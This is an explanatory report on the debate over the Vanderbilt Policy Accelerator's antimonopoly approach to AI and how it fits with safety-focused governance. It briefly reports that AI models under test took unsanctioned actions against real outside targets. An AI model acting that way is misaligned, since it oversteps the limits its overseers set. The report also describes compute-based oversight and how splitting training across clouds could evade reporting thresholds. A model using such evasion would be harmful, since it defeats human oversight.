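# The debate over the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's antimonopoly approach to AI and safety-focused governance

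## What the Accelerator proposed in 2023

Since 2023 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, has argued that the United States should govern artificial intelligence with the kind of law it once applied to railroads, telephone networks and electric utilities. It has also argued that the government should build and run some AI of its own. Other people who want AI regulated favour safety-focused governance, which aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable models through testing before release, security standards, limits on access and slower development. Since 2024 people have debated whether the Accelerator's programme would weaken the United States against China, and whether it would help or hinder oversight of the most dangerous systems.

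Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor, directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Robertson (2024), in *The looming AI monopolies*, described him as a longtime aide to Senator Elizabeth Warren. His co-author Tejas Narechania teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, and had already argued that machine learning resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Their main statement is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the Accelerator released in October 2023 and the *Yale Law & Policy Review* published the following year. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the Accelerator's running list of its AI work, includes a 2025 plan for regulating cloud computing by Asad Ramzanali, later the centre's director of AI and technology policy, and a 2026 proposal on neutrality that he co-wrote.

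### The AI stack

The AI stack is the supply chain of AI, in four layers: chips, cloud computing, models (with their data) and applications. A question typed into ChatGPT uses all four. In 2023, the ChatGPT application called a model, GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Azure used chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

Concentration is greatest at the bottom of the AI stack. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates that Nvidia held between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI graphics processors. Only TSMC and Samsung could make the smallest chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML supplied the necessary lithography machines, at up to $200 million each. As chips grow more sophisticated, fewer firms can make them, and firms further up the stack compete for a scarce supply.

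Cloud companies rent out the computing power in their data centres. Amazon had more than 30 per cent of this market, Microsoft close to 20, and Google less. The market is concentrated partly because of fixed costs, the money a firm must spend before it serves its first customer, and partly because of economies of scale, which let a giant data-centre operator survive on margins that would ruin a small one. Customers also tend to stay with their provider, because moving means rewriting software and finding staff who know the other system, and some providers charge "egress fees" to anyone who takes data out. Some businesses have said they would not switch even for a 20 per cent discount.

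These costs carry over to the model layer. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that other products can build on. Training one takes a great deal of computing, good data are expensive to collect and clean, and a model already on the market can learn from its users in ways a new one cannot. The authors conclude that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models will emerge for each kind of use. For language models, "a few" has been the better guess. In January 2026, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies whose models start-ups depend on. The application layer is more crowded because adapting a model costs a tiny fraction of what training one does.

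Sitaraman and Narechania worry at least as much about a company owning several layers as about its size within one. In a January 2024 Politico essay, *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How*, they imagine an AI legal-services company that rents its computing from Amazon. If Amazon entered the same business, it could charge the company more for computing, give it worse service, or copy its ideas using what the cloud division can see. Investors who foresee this may never fund the company.

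Antitrust law covers some of this conduct, but Narechania and Sitaraman expect enforcement to come too late. Cases take years and deal with one company at a time, and the courts have narrowed the grounds for winning. In 2009, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a claim by internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own retail service at low prices. Their antimonopoly approach keeps antitrust suits and adds regulation and public provision that shape the market in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman concede in a footnote that such rules can go wrong, for instance by creating new barriers to entry.

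### The tools, applied to Google

Google is one of the article's examples of a company that operates in every layer. In 2023 it designed AI chips, ran a cloud platform, held enormous amounts of data, trained its own models and offered applications such as the chatbot Bard. Each tool would change Google in a different way.

Structural separation bars a company that provides one layer from owning businesses in another layer that depends on it. The historical model is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads, with one exception, from carrying commodities produced by companies in which they had a stake. Coal was the leading case, since a railroad that owned mines had an incentive to deny wagons to rival mines. In the Politico essay, the authors also cite the old rule that keeps banks out of commercial business. In AI, they most favour separating the cloud from every layer above it. Google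 Cloud would become a separate company, and the developer of Google's models would be one of its customers. Google's chips might stay with the cloud, because the authors see possible technical benefits in designing the two together and suggest that regulators could leave them joined for now.

This separation is vertical, meaning that it divides layers from each other. The article does not propose a horizontal break-up, which would divide a single layer among competitors, for instance by splitting Google's model-building staff into two rival laboratories. Vertical separation would not immediately change the number of companies training frontier models (the most capable at a given time), but that number could later rise or fall. It could rise because new developers would no longer have to rent from a cloud provider that also has its own developer to favour. It could fall because Google's developer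 would lose a wealthy parent company, and a rule that also covered minority stakes would cut OpenAI off from Microsoft's money and Anthropic from Amazon's. Narechania and Sitaraman do not estimate either effect.

A neutrality rule would let Google keep all its businesses but require it to serve similar customers on similar terms. Regulated carriers and utilities historically had to publish their prices and charge everyone those prices. The authors also point to net neutrality, a more recent example, which prevents an internet provider such as Comcast from slowing down Netflix to help its own streaming service. Google Cloud would have to post its prices and give a rival model developer the same deal as Google's own. A rule at the model layer would similarly protect outside companies that build applications on Google's models. The authors think neutrality is harder to enforce than separation.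 A regulator can easily see that a company owns a forbidden business, but favouritism in contracts and technical settings is harder to detect, and the victims may be afraid to complain. They would still want neutrality alongside separation, because an independent cloud company could also favour some customers over others.

Interoperability rules make it easier to switch providers. American regulators once made telephone companies connect with each other's networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switched. A comparable rule for AI might let a developer train a model on Google's cloud and run it on Microsoft's, or move an application from Google's model to OpenAI's through a common interface. The article also raises the more ambitious possibility of requiring competitors to train a shared model together while each keeps its data on its own systems, a technique known as federated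 learning.

A public option is a service that government provides itself, alongside private ones, such as libraries and parcel post. Google would lose nothing directly, but a researcher or a small firm could rent computing from a government supercomputer instead, and Google would have to take that alternative into account when setting prices. The authors claim only that this would increase competition marginally. They worry that the National AI Research Resource, a federal plan to give researchers computing power, could end up buying that power from the same big cloud companies, and so would not be a real public option. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) uses the term "public AI" for public options combined with utility-style regulation of private firms.

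The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had already committed $52.7 billion to semiconductors as industrial policy, meaning public investment to build up domestic production. Narechania and Sitaraman ask officials to consider whether such money strengthens a dominant firm or helps a challenger, which could lead them to award a grant or contract to someone other than Google. They also suggest cooperatives, in which users own a cloud or govern a model. The article does not include limits on foreign ownership, which American law has long imposed on airlines and broadcasters. For an American company like Google, such limits would mainly restrict who could buy a stake.

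### What the public said

The Accelerator released a poll along with the article, titled *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023). The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,006 American adults between September 8 and 11, 2023, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Sixty-two per cent of respondents, and 54 per cent of Republicans, supported "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence".

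Most of the higher figures followed a short briefing. Respondents heard that Amazon, Microsoft and Google "have captured the market for processing power", and that utility regulation would mean equal access for small businesses and transparent, uniform prices; 76 per cent then agreed with regulating big tech companies as public utilities. The pollsters gave an argument from each side on "a proposal to break up the big AI companies", and 68 per cent were in favour. The briefing for that question was about companies controlling "all aspects" of AI, which suggests vertical separation, but respondents could also have pictured a horizontal break-up.

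The poll also found that 73 per cent supported a publicly run "technology hub" to compete with private AI companies. Only half the sample was asked that question, which raises its margin of error to about five points. *New Poll* (2023), the press release posted by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, describes the hub as a "publicly run cloud computing system", a phrase that respondents never heard. The poll is decent evidence that Americans of both parties distrusted the big technology companies, but much weaker evidence that they supported particular policy tools. None of the published questions mentioned China, dangerous capabilities or the pace of development.

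### Safety rules in 2023, and what the authors made of them

At the time, safety-focused governance consisted largely of proposals and promises. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other well-known figures in technology called for a pause in AI development. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts. President Biden's executive order of October 30 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) pointed out in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* that all national action up to that point had come from the executive branch, so the next president could undo it. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argued in *Frontier AI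 Regulation* for going further, with strong oversight, reporting requirements and risk management for the most advanced systems.

Narechania and Sitaraman mention the pause letter and Altman's appeal on their first page, then narrow their focus to market concentration and its harms. They say explicitly that they are not offering a comprehensive approach to AI. The disasters they discuss come mostly from dependence on too few suppliers: a war that stops chip production in Taiwan, a failure at one cloud company that takes down dozens of services, and a flawed medical model with no alternative in a pandemic. In a short passage on misuse, they write that the stack's bottlenecks are useful places to regulate if the concern is bad actors. Lawmakers could hold cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do, which would push them to screen users, or could require everyone who uses a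 cloud or a model to have a licence. They acknowledge in a footnote that compliance costs might keep new firms out.

*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania's October 2023 policy brief, gave licensing its own section and cited airline pilots and nuclear power plants as precedents. It suggested that government might restrict entry so that certain foundation models do not pose substantial risks to health and safety, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medical systems that contain AI. Applications might also have to register with the model or cloud they use, so that officials could trace dangerous behaviour afterwards. The journal article has no section on licensing, and the Politico essay gives the idea one sentence. So Sitaraman and Narechania were open to safety licensing in 2023, but they never worked out how a licence would operate,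 who would test a model, or what result would keep it off the market.

### Where the two programmes can collide

Narechania and Sitaraman say their rules would encourage innovation. Most of the innovation they describe is in applications, which could flourish even if frontier training slowed down. But one benefit their brief gives for a cheap public cloud and public data is that more people could build their own foundation models. Anyone who wants time to test each generation of models before the next one arrives may see that as a drawback.

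Access is harder to reconcile with safety, because a neutrality rule requires a company to serve all customers, with limited exceptions, while a safety rule may require it to turn some away. The brief proposes both kinds of rule. Cloud providers would have to know their customers, as banks do, and model companies would need checks to ensure fair access, fair pricing and safety. The brief does not specify which duty prevails when a provider thinks a paying customer is dangerous.

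The two sides may also want different numbers of developers. With more companies at the frontier, a safety regulator has more to inspect and each company has more reason to hurry. With fewer, each has more of the economic and political power that the article warns about. However, *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How* accepts that monopolistic scale may be desirable in some layers if government regulates it closely, and a brief by the same authors cites the railroads that wasted fortunes on competing tracks before going bankrupt or merging. A few licensed and closely regulated developers would fit both that reasoning and much safety-focused governance.

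The Accelerator would give public agencies a large role, arguing that they know more about technology than judges do and answer to voters. ArcaMax's syndicated commentary *How can Congress regulate AI?* argues that the technology industry could come to dominate a new AI agency, and that government would do better to license independent auditors. The commentary addresses licensing proposals in general, not the Accelerator's in particular, but its objection applies equally to a utility regulator for the cloud. Public provision adds another difficulty, because a government that trains models would have to decide whether its own models were safe to release.

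## The argument over China and government-built AI, 2024 to mid-2025

In July 2024 Sam Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that either the United States and its allies would shape the future of AI or authoritarian governments would. That September the Accelerator published an answer, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, who had spent seven years working at the White House. They dispute an argument that had become common in Washington, that America needs national champions, dominant domestic firms that can compete with China's, and so the government should fund research and avoid restraining them.

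They instead propose public AI, which combines public options with utility-style regulation, and they add limits on foreign ownership. They set aside the dispute over whether companies should release their models openly.

### The case for public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that competition and public investment produce more innovation than a few protected giants would. Companies with little competition and no regulation tend to stop innovating and to obstruct rivals that innovate. Google and Amazon already faced antitrust suits over their older businesses, and Sitaraman and Pascal expect the same conduct in AI. Their case for public investment relies on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who has documented the federal government's role in many technological breakthroughs. Her history is better evidence for public funding than for public ownership, since companies and universities did much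 of the work the government paid for.

They also worry that a government with only one supplier is exposed to that supplier's prices, failures and politics. They cite Elon Musk's acknowledgement that he withheld Starlink's satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack, and the CrowdStrike software outage of July 2024. An agency with its own data centres, models and engineers could do without a difficult contractor, which might lead the contractor to offer better terms. The agency would be only partly independent, because the plan covers data centres, data, models and staff but not chip factories. A government cloud would still need Nvidia's designs and TSMC's production.

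The third claim is that companies underinvest in safety. Safety research is a public good, because the company that does it pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Sitaraman and Pascal conclude that the government should be at the cutting edge of this research, and that public employees and independent researchers need the means to build their own frontier models. They do not explain why access to the companies' models would not be enough.

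Finally, they say that if a system with catastrophic abilities ever appears, public employees should be the first to deal with it. A classified facility would make the system easier to contain. Companies have a commercial incentive to release a product before testing it properly. The government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets. The authors acknowledge that the same government spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, so they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

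### The China objection

Sitaraman and Pascal respond to four people on China, none of whom was writing about the Accelerator. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that breaking up American technology companies would let Chinese ones dominate. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, preferred to let the industry regulate itself, and said in 2021 that China was not stopping things because of regulation. The other two developed the argument at length.

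In *Tech Regulation Can Harm National Security* (2022), James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued that military power rests on economic strength, which now requires strong technology companies. He accepted that these companies needed some regulation, but pointed to Europe as a warning. He calculated that if the American economy had grown only as fast as Germany's and France's, China's would have overtaken it in the first decade of this century, and he blamed Europe's slower growth mainly on regulation. But his specific evidence is about European privacy law, which economists have linked to fewer apps and less investment. That law is a poor guide to the effects of the Accelerator's tools, which are mostly rules about who may own what and on what terms they must sell.

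In *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Robert Atkinson attacked Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and her allies. He argued that Washington is too deep in debt to match China's subsidies, so American companies will have to pay for the research themselves, and only very large ones can. In 2021 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent more on research and development than the 81 biggest Chinese spenders combined. Atkinson wrote that many smaller firms lack the scale to survive competition from state-backed rivals. CSIS's *Beyond Economics*, which Lewis co-wrote the same month, likewise warned that the Biden administration's antitrust policy could give China the advantage. In October 2025 ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* again urged Washington to strengthen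 its large technology companies.

Atkinson's argument is strongest against the Accelerator's proposal for structural separation, which would shrink the companies he wants to protect. It also counts against a public option, because a government that cannot afford to subsidise chip factories may not be able to afford its own frontier models. Sitaraman and Pascal do not estimate what their public option would cost. The argument is weaker against a neutrality rule, which would leave the big companies intact but limit what they could earn by favouring themselves.

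Sitaraman and Pascal reply, in part, that companies pursue profit, which sometimes conflicts with the national interest. Most of the large technology companies operated in China, relied on it to make their hardware, or had tried to enter its market. Members of Congress had asked for an investigation of Microsoft's $1.5 billion deal with an AI firm in Abu Dhabi. This fairly answers anyone who treats the companies as instruments of American policy, but it does little to support separation, because an independent cloud company would have the same reasons to sell abroad. Export controls and a government-built AI system address the problem more directly.

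### What happened to Bell Labs

The rest of their reply concerns Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T's telephone monopoly, where the transistor was invented. Atkinson blamed the 1984 break-up of AT&T for the lab's decline and the rise of foreign equipment makers. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that AT&T was a tightly regulated monopoly and that its regulated profits paid for the research. They concede in a footnote that others think regulated monopoly was less innovative than competition and would prefer horizontal break-ups.

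The example of Bell Labs supports their case for regulation but not for structural separation. Until 1984 AT&T was closely regulated, but it also owned the local telephone networks, a long-distance service, the equipment maker Western Electric and the laboratory. Structural separation forbids this kind of vertical integration. On this evidence alone, Google should keep its cloud and its models together under a strict regulator.

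The years after 1984 offer much better support for separation. AT&T had to give up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. Those companies had to offer every long-distance carrier equal access and could not manufacture equipment. So the settlement combined separation with neutrality, as Narechania and Sitaraman want to do in AI.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting by US-based inventors in technologies Bell worked on with patenting in similar technologies where Bell was not active. After the break-up, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 per cent relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's successor companies filed an estimated 24 per cent fewer patents than they would have without the break-up, but their output of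 top inventions did not fall. The industry also spent more on research, so its companies were probably not just patenting more of what they already did.

Regulation without separation had achieved less. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied a 1956 settlement that forced Bell to license its existing patents for free but left its telephone monopoly intact. Innovation building on those patents increased, but only outside telecommunications. A monopolist can also withhold its own inventions. *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) recounts that Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, and that management held it back because it feared people would make fewer calls.

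These studies are strong evidence that the break-up did not damage American innovation, at least up to 1990, when the main comparison ends. They do not settle Atkinson's complaint about foreign manufacturers, because a country can patent more and still lose market share. Lewis accepted that the break-up had released a wave of innovation, but objected that "it is no longer 1982" and that nobody had shown that monopolies were holding America back now.

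Schnitzer and Watzinger say the lesson applies to AI if today's companies control something their competitors need, and if competitors are ready to enter once the obstruction ends. A telephone maker in 1980 had to use Bell's local lines, whereas a model developer today can choose among three large clouds but needs billions of dollars whichever it picks. Separating the cloud would therefore probably help new application companies more than new frontier developers.

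### Lockwood's critique

The most detailed criticism of the paper itself came six days after its release, from Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who builds very large computing systems. His *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) went through the paper passage by passage. He warned readers that he was not an expert in AI or policy, knew little about government outside the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, and spoke for no employer. He did not name his employer. According to his résumé, it was Microsoft, where he worked on systems for its largest AI training customers. Microsoft would have had much to lose from structural separation, but Lockwood had also spent almost seven years at a government supercomputing centre, so he knew both of the workplaces he was comparing.

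Lockwood's main objection is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public employees with a sense of mission to cost less than contractors. Lockwood calls this absurd for AI, where the government would have to pay some researchers more than the president earns. He says money would not be enough either, because ambitious engineers dislike slow decisions and colleagues who can't be fired. He also asks what would happen to a public data centre full of expensive chips when Congress fails to pass a budget.

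Sitaraman and Pascal anticipate the hiring objection but do not really answer it. They write that rebuilding the government's technical staff is one of the purposes of public AI, and cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed as proof that the government can move quickly. Lockwood replies that such projects succeeded where business had no commercial interest. Warp Speed supports neither side well. Vaccines are commercial products, which contradicts Lockwood's rule, but private companies developed and made them with public money, an arrangement closer to the partnerships he favours than to a government laboratory.

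Those partnerships are his second theme. The Energy Department owns some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but contractors run several of its laboratories, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the machines. Lockwood thinks this record is a far better comparison for AI than the late and overpriced weapons contracts that Sitaraman and Pascal discuss. They mention the department's AI plans mainly to complain that these would rely on private infrastructure. Later events partly support both sides. In 2026, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted the Energy Department's Darío Gil as saying that government and universities lack enough computing for AI. Sitaraman and Pascal had described this shortage, and the department is relying on industry partners to fix it, as Lockwood would have advised.

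Lockwood also rejects the railroad analogy. He argues that railroads and coal are each useful to many other customers, whereas a data centre is worthless without AI chips and the chips are worthless without a model to train. This does not defeat the case for separation, because separate owners can still trade with each other. A telephone is equally useless without a line, and separating the companies that provided them worked well. Lockwood's comparison of Intel, which makes the chips it designs, with the more successful Nvidia, which does not, even suggests that technology companies can thrive without owning every stage of production.

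His argument that AI companies can move is stronger. An electric utility has to be near its customers, but developers can train a model wherever they find land, power, cooling and money, including in friendly democracies with lighter rules. Sitaraman and Pascal do not answer this directly. Their proposed limits on exports and foreign ownership might slow such a move, and the US government could apply neutrality rules to anyone selling to Americans, but they do not develop either possibility.

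Lockwood was most critical of the idea that the government should build frontier models to study their safety. It would have to compete with the largest AI companies, which he called "not tractable, full stop". He preferred that the government earn the companies' trust and work with them. In his later notes, *Government's role in AI*, he still thought it was too late for the government to lead in AI, but he listed trustworthiness, safety and security among the areas where it has a special interest. A public body that tests private models would be compatible with this view, and it would need far fewer people and chips than one that trains its own. But it would not give the government the independence that Sitaraman and Pascal want, and a company could refuse to cooperate. Lockwood doubted that any major technology firm would withhold an important product from the government over politics.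 The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic makes that doubt harder to sustain.

### Who should handle a dangerous system

The two sides also disagree about where a dangerous system would be safest. Lockwood says the sites where companies train frontier models are at least as secure as classified data centres, because the companies fear the same foreign spies. He sees no proof that the government keeps secrets better, since private firms are not allowed to guard nuclear weapons and so their record can't be compared with the government's. He also says nobody he knows in the industry plans to release a superintelligence to the public as soon as it exists, and that running one would cost too much anyway.

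Neither side offers much evidence. Lockwood relies on his acquaintances, and commercial plans can change when a competitor gets close. Sitaraman and Pascal rely on the government's record with bombs and viruses, which do not try to escape. Protecting a model from spies is also a different task from containing it. Less than two years later, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute had all disclosed that models under test had taken unsanctioned actions against real outside targets. These disclosures count against confidence in both companies and governments.

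### DeepSeek and public AI abroad

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled those of the leading American companies, and each side could cite it as support. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Sitaraman wrote that a small firm had matched or beaten the giants with a fraction of their resources. He took this as a warning against relying on national champions, arguing that competition drives innovation in the long run.

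DeepSeek weakens Atkinson's claim that only giants can keep up. It gives less support to the Accelerator's remedies, because nothing in the episode shows that American developers would have done better under separate ownership. It also suggests that newcomers can enter the model layer more easily than the 2023 article anticipated, and Sitaraman now described that layer as more competitive than chips or the cloud. By the end of 2026, the best openly available models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest American models by some months. If a lead that short is worth having, even a modest delay caused by reorganising the industry could matter. But American developers also face real competition from China, whatever happens to competition at home.

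In May 2025 the Accelerator published *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a study of government AI programmes in Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Canada, the European Union, Singapore, China and the United States. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) sorted the programmes into outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. They used "public AI" more broadly than the 2024 paper did, to include partnerships with private firms. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, only some of the efforts involve AI resources that a government runs itself.

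The trend has continued. The CNAS (2026) index of "sovereign AI" projects, which governments use to try to reduce their technological dependence on others, grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026. So the Accelerator is right that public involvement in AI is now normal. But the number of projects doesn't show whether a government can build a frontier model as good as the companies' own, which Lockwood doubts.

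Public ownership drew a fiercer attack in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent tax on large AI and computing firms to create a $7 trillion public fund. The bill would also split off companies' AI businesses and give the government considerable control over them. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman predicted that the bill would politicise the industry and give China the lead in AI.

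Thierer and Thielman were not writing about the Accelerator, and much of their criticism does not apply to its programme. A public option leaves private companies privately owned, and the Accelerator would separate layers of the AI stack, which is easier than deciding which parts of Google count as AI. But they also warn that separation would cut off the profits from other businesses that companies use to pay for AI. That objection does apply, and the Accelerator's 2024 paper does not say how a model developer separated from its parent would replace the money.

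## Rules for clouds and models, and the right to refuse a customer, 2025 to mid-2026

In 2025 the Accelerator's Asad Ramzanali spoke at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* he urged policymakers to divide AI into the layers of the stack, find the problems in each layer today, and apply remedies that have worked before. He compared the AI stack to the railroad economy of the early twentieth century, in which coal corresponded to chips, railroads to the cloud, steel mills to models, and mass-produced goods to applications. He said that railroads once held 90 per cent of the coal market and that lawmakers responded with rules against discriminatory pricing.

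He took the word "normal" from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses the word to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

People who worry about frontier models take that possibility seriously, but Ramzanali's method is of little use to them. It starts from existing harms and looks for a precedent, while the harms they fear most have not happened yet. Railroads are a poor precedent for those harms because a locomotive does not gain new abilities every few months or do things its owner never ordered. Ramzanali did not discuss testing models before release or protecting them from theft.

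The "normal technology" camp has since said more about such risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one defence among many, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. The Accelerator has not adopted this position. It came closest to the subject in January 2026, when Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) wrote in *AI Neutrality* that models able to improve themselves better than humans can might give one company a lasting monopoly. They did not ask whether anyone could control such a model.

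### A bill for the cloud

In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) turned the ideas of 2023 into a draft federal bill. The market had changed little, judging by the shares he gave in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a magazine article from the end of 2025.

A year after enactment, the bill's structural separation rule would bar any company that rents out computing infrastructure from owning a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or online software. Amazon's shop, Microsoft's Office and Google's search engine all use AI, so in practice the three companies' cloud businesses would have to become independent. The new cloud companies could still design chips, but they could not hold a stake in a model developer if the stake gave them sensitive business information or influence over strategy.

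The neutrality rule would cover access, prices and quality of service, and would ban volume discounts, free credits for new customers and egress fees. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for triple damages. In his explanation, Ramzanali limits the duty to customers who want "lawful and reasonable use", but the bill itself omits those words and has no security exception. Providers would have to publish their policies on denying service, so he evidently expects some refusals. Sanctions and other laws would also still apply. But a cloud company that cut off a customer it found suspicious, on its own judgement, would take a legal risk.

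The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish a yearly list of the kinds of service that must work across clouds, and customers could move their data for free. The Department of Homeland Security would designate the cloud as critical infrastructure. That status would help the government share threat intelligence, keep track of data centres and direct computing capacity to defence in an emergency, though it imposes no regulation by itself.

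Discourse Magazine's earlier article *How to Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing* argued that lighter regulation would do more for competition by encouraging investment and letting providers differ from one another. It did not address Ramzanali's bill, but its objection applies well to his ban on volume discounts. Under the ban, large customers would probably pay more, and small ones would gain only if providers lowered their list prices.

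### Supervising AI through the cloud

Many safety researchers see an advantage in the concentration that troubles Ramzanali. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, measure it and deny it to people, and because a handful of firms control its production.

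*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies this to cloud companies. A provider's billing records already show how many chips a customer has and for how long. The provider could probably also tell from its technical data whether the customer is training a large model or running one, without reading the customer's code. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run, which the paper equates to around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working for 90 days. Very few customers could rent that much, and a provider could check who they were, keep records, alert the government and, if the law allowed, cut them off. One provider often serves several AI developers, so regulators would have fewer companies to deal with.

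Structural separation would leave most of this intact, because it divides companies vertically and does not directly add cloud providers. It might also improve supervision. Heim and colleagues warn that when a cloud provider owns or partners closely with an AI developer, the two have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest antitrust law as one way to limit such ties. Although they were not writing about the Accelerator, their warning is the best safety argument for its favourite remedy. An independent Google Cloud would have less reason to cover for Google's model developers, although it would still want to keep a very large customer happy.

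Other parts of the bill would make supervision harder. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Ramzanali would order the department to finish the rule but delete the provisions on training. He cites civil society groups that doubted that the reporting was based on proven risks or could work. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the reporting to American developers. The deletion is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 article's interest in using the stack's bottlenecks against bad actors.

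The bill also exempts computing that a company owns and uses itself. Ramzanali acknowledges that this would let a developer such as Meta stay vertically integrated. After losing its cloud, Google could do the same by building new data centres for its own models, and no outside provider would then see what it trained. Egan and Heim suggested in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that large technology companies should perhaps keep records of their internal computing too. Congress could add that duty to the Accelerator's bill without changing the rest.

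Interoperability creates a different problem. One of Ramzanali's examples is a life-science company that uses Amazon's cloud, analyses its business on Microsoft's, trains genomic models on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and deploys them on Google's. Someone worried about biological weapons would want at least one provider to see all of that work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a malicious developer could split a training run among several clouds to keep each part below a reporting threshold, and that providers would struggle to notice unless they shared information.

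But this problem is growing even without the Accelerator's proposals. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, on computers spread across continents. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect such methods to make training harder to detect and shut down, though they add that the methods could also reduce concentrations of power. Requiring cloud companies to share warnings about suspicious customers would address the danger more directly than keeping it expensive for everyone to switch providers.

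### Windsurf and the neutrality rule for models

*AI Neutrality* addresses foundation models, the layer above clouds. Ramzanali and Rajan base their case on Windsurf, a start-up whose software writes and reviews computer code. By April 2025 it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to some Claude models.

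An Anthropic spokesperson spoke of saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding product, Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf. Some of Windsurf's users left for rival products. The sale to OpenAI never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained.

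The proposed rule would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability, access and the availability of model versions. A provider could sell different tiers of service, but could not favour its own applications or those of its investors and partners, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for unlawful activity, the AI efforts of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. In *Net Neutrality for AI*, a shorter version, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator concedes that some people might see a refusal to help a rival as normal and perhaps healthy competition, but it finds the conflict of interest over Claude Code more troubling.

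### Is the model market concentrated?

The case for neutrality is stronger if customers have few alternatives. Ramzanali and Rajan rely on Menlo Ventures' estimates of what businesses spend on access to models, which give Anthropic 40 per cent, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. They do not mention that Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic. That stake is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's estimated lead, but it matters less for their argument, which depends on the combined share of the top three companies.

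American merger regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Menlo's figures give a total of more than 2,800, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under the 2023 federal guidelines. But the figures leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, so they overstate how much businesses depend on the leading companies.

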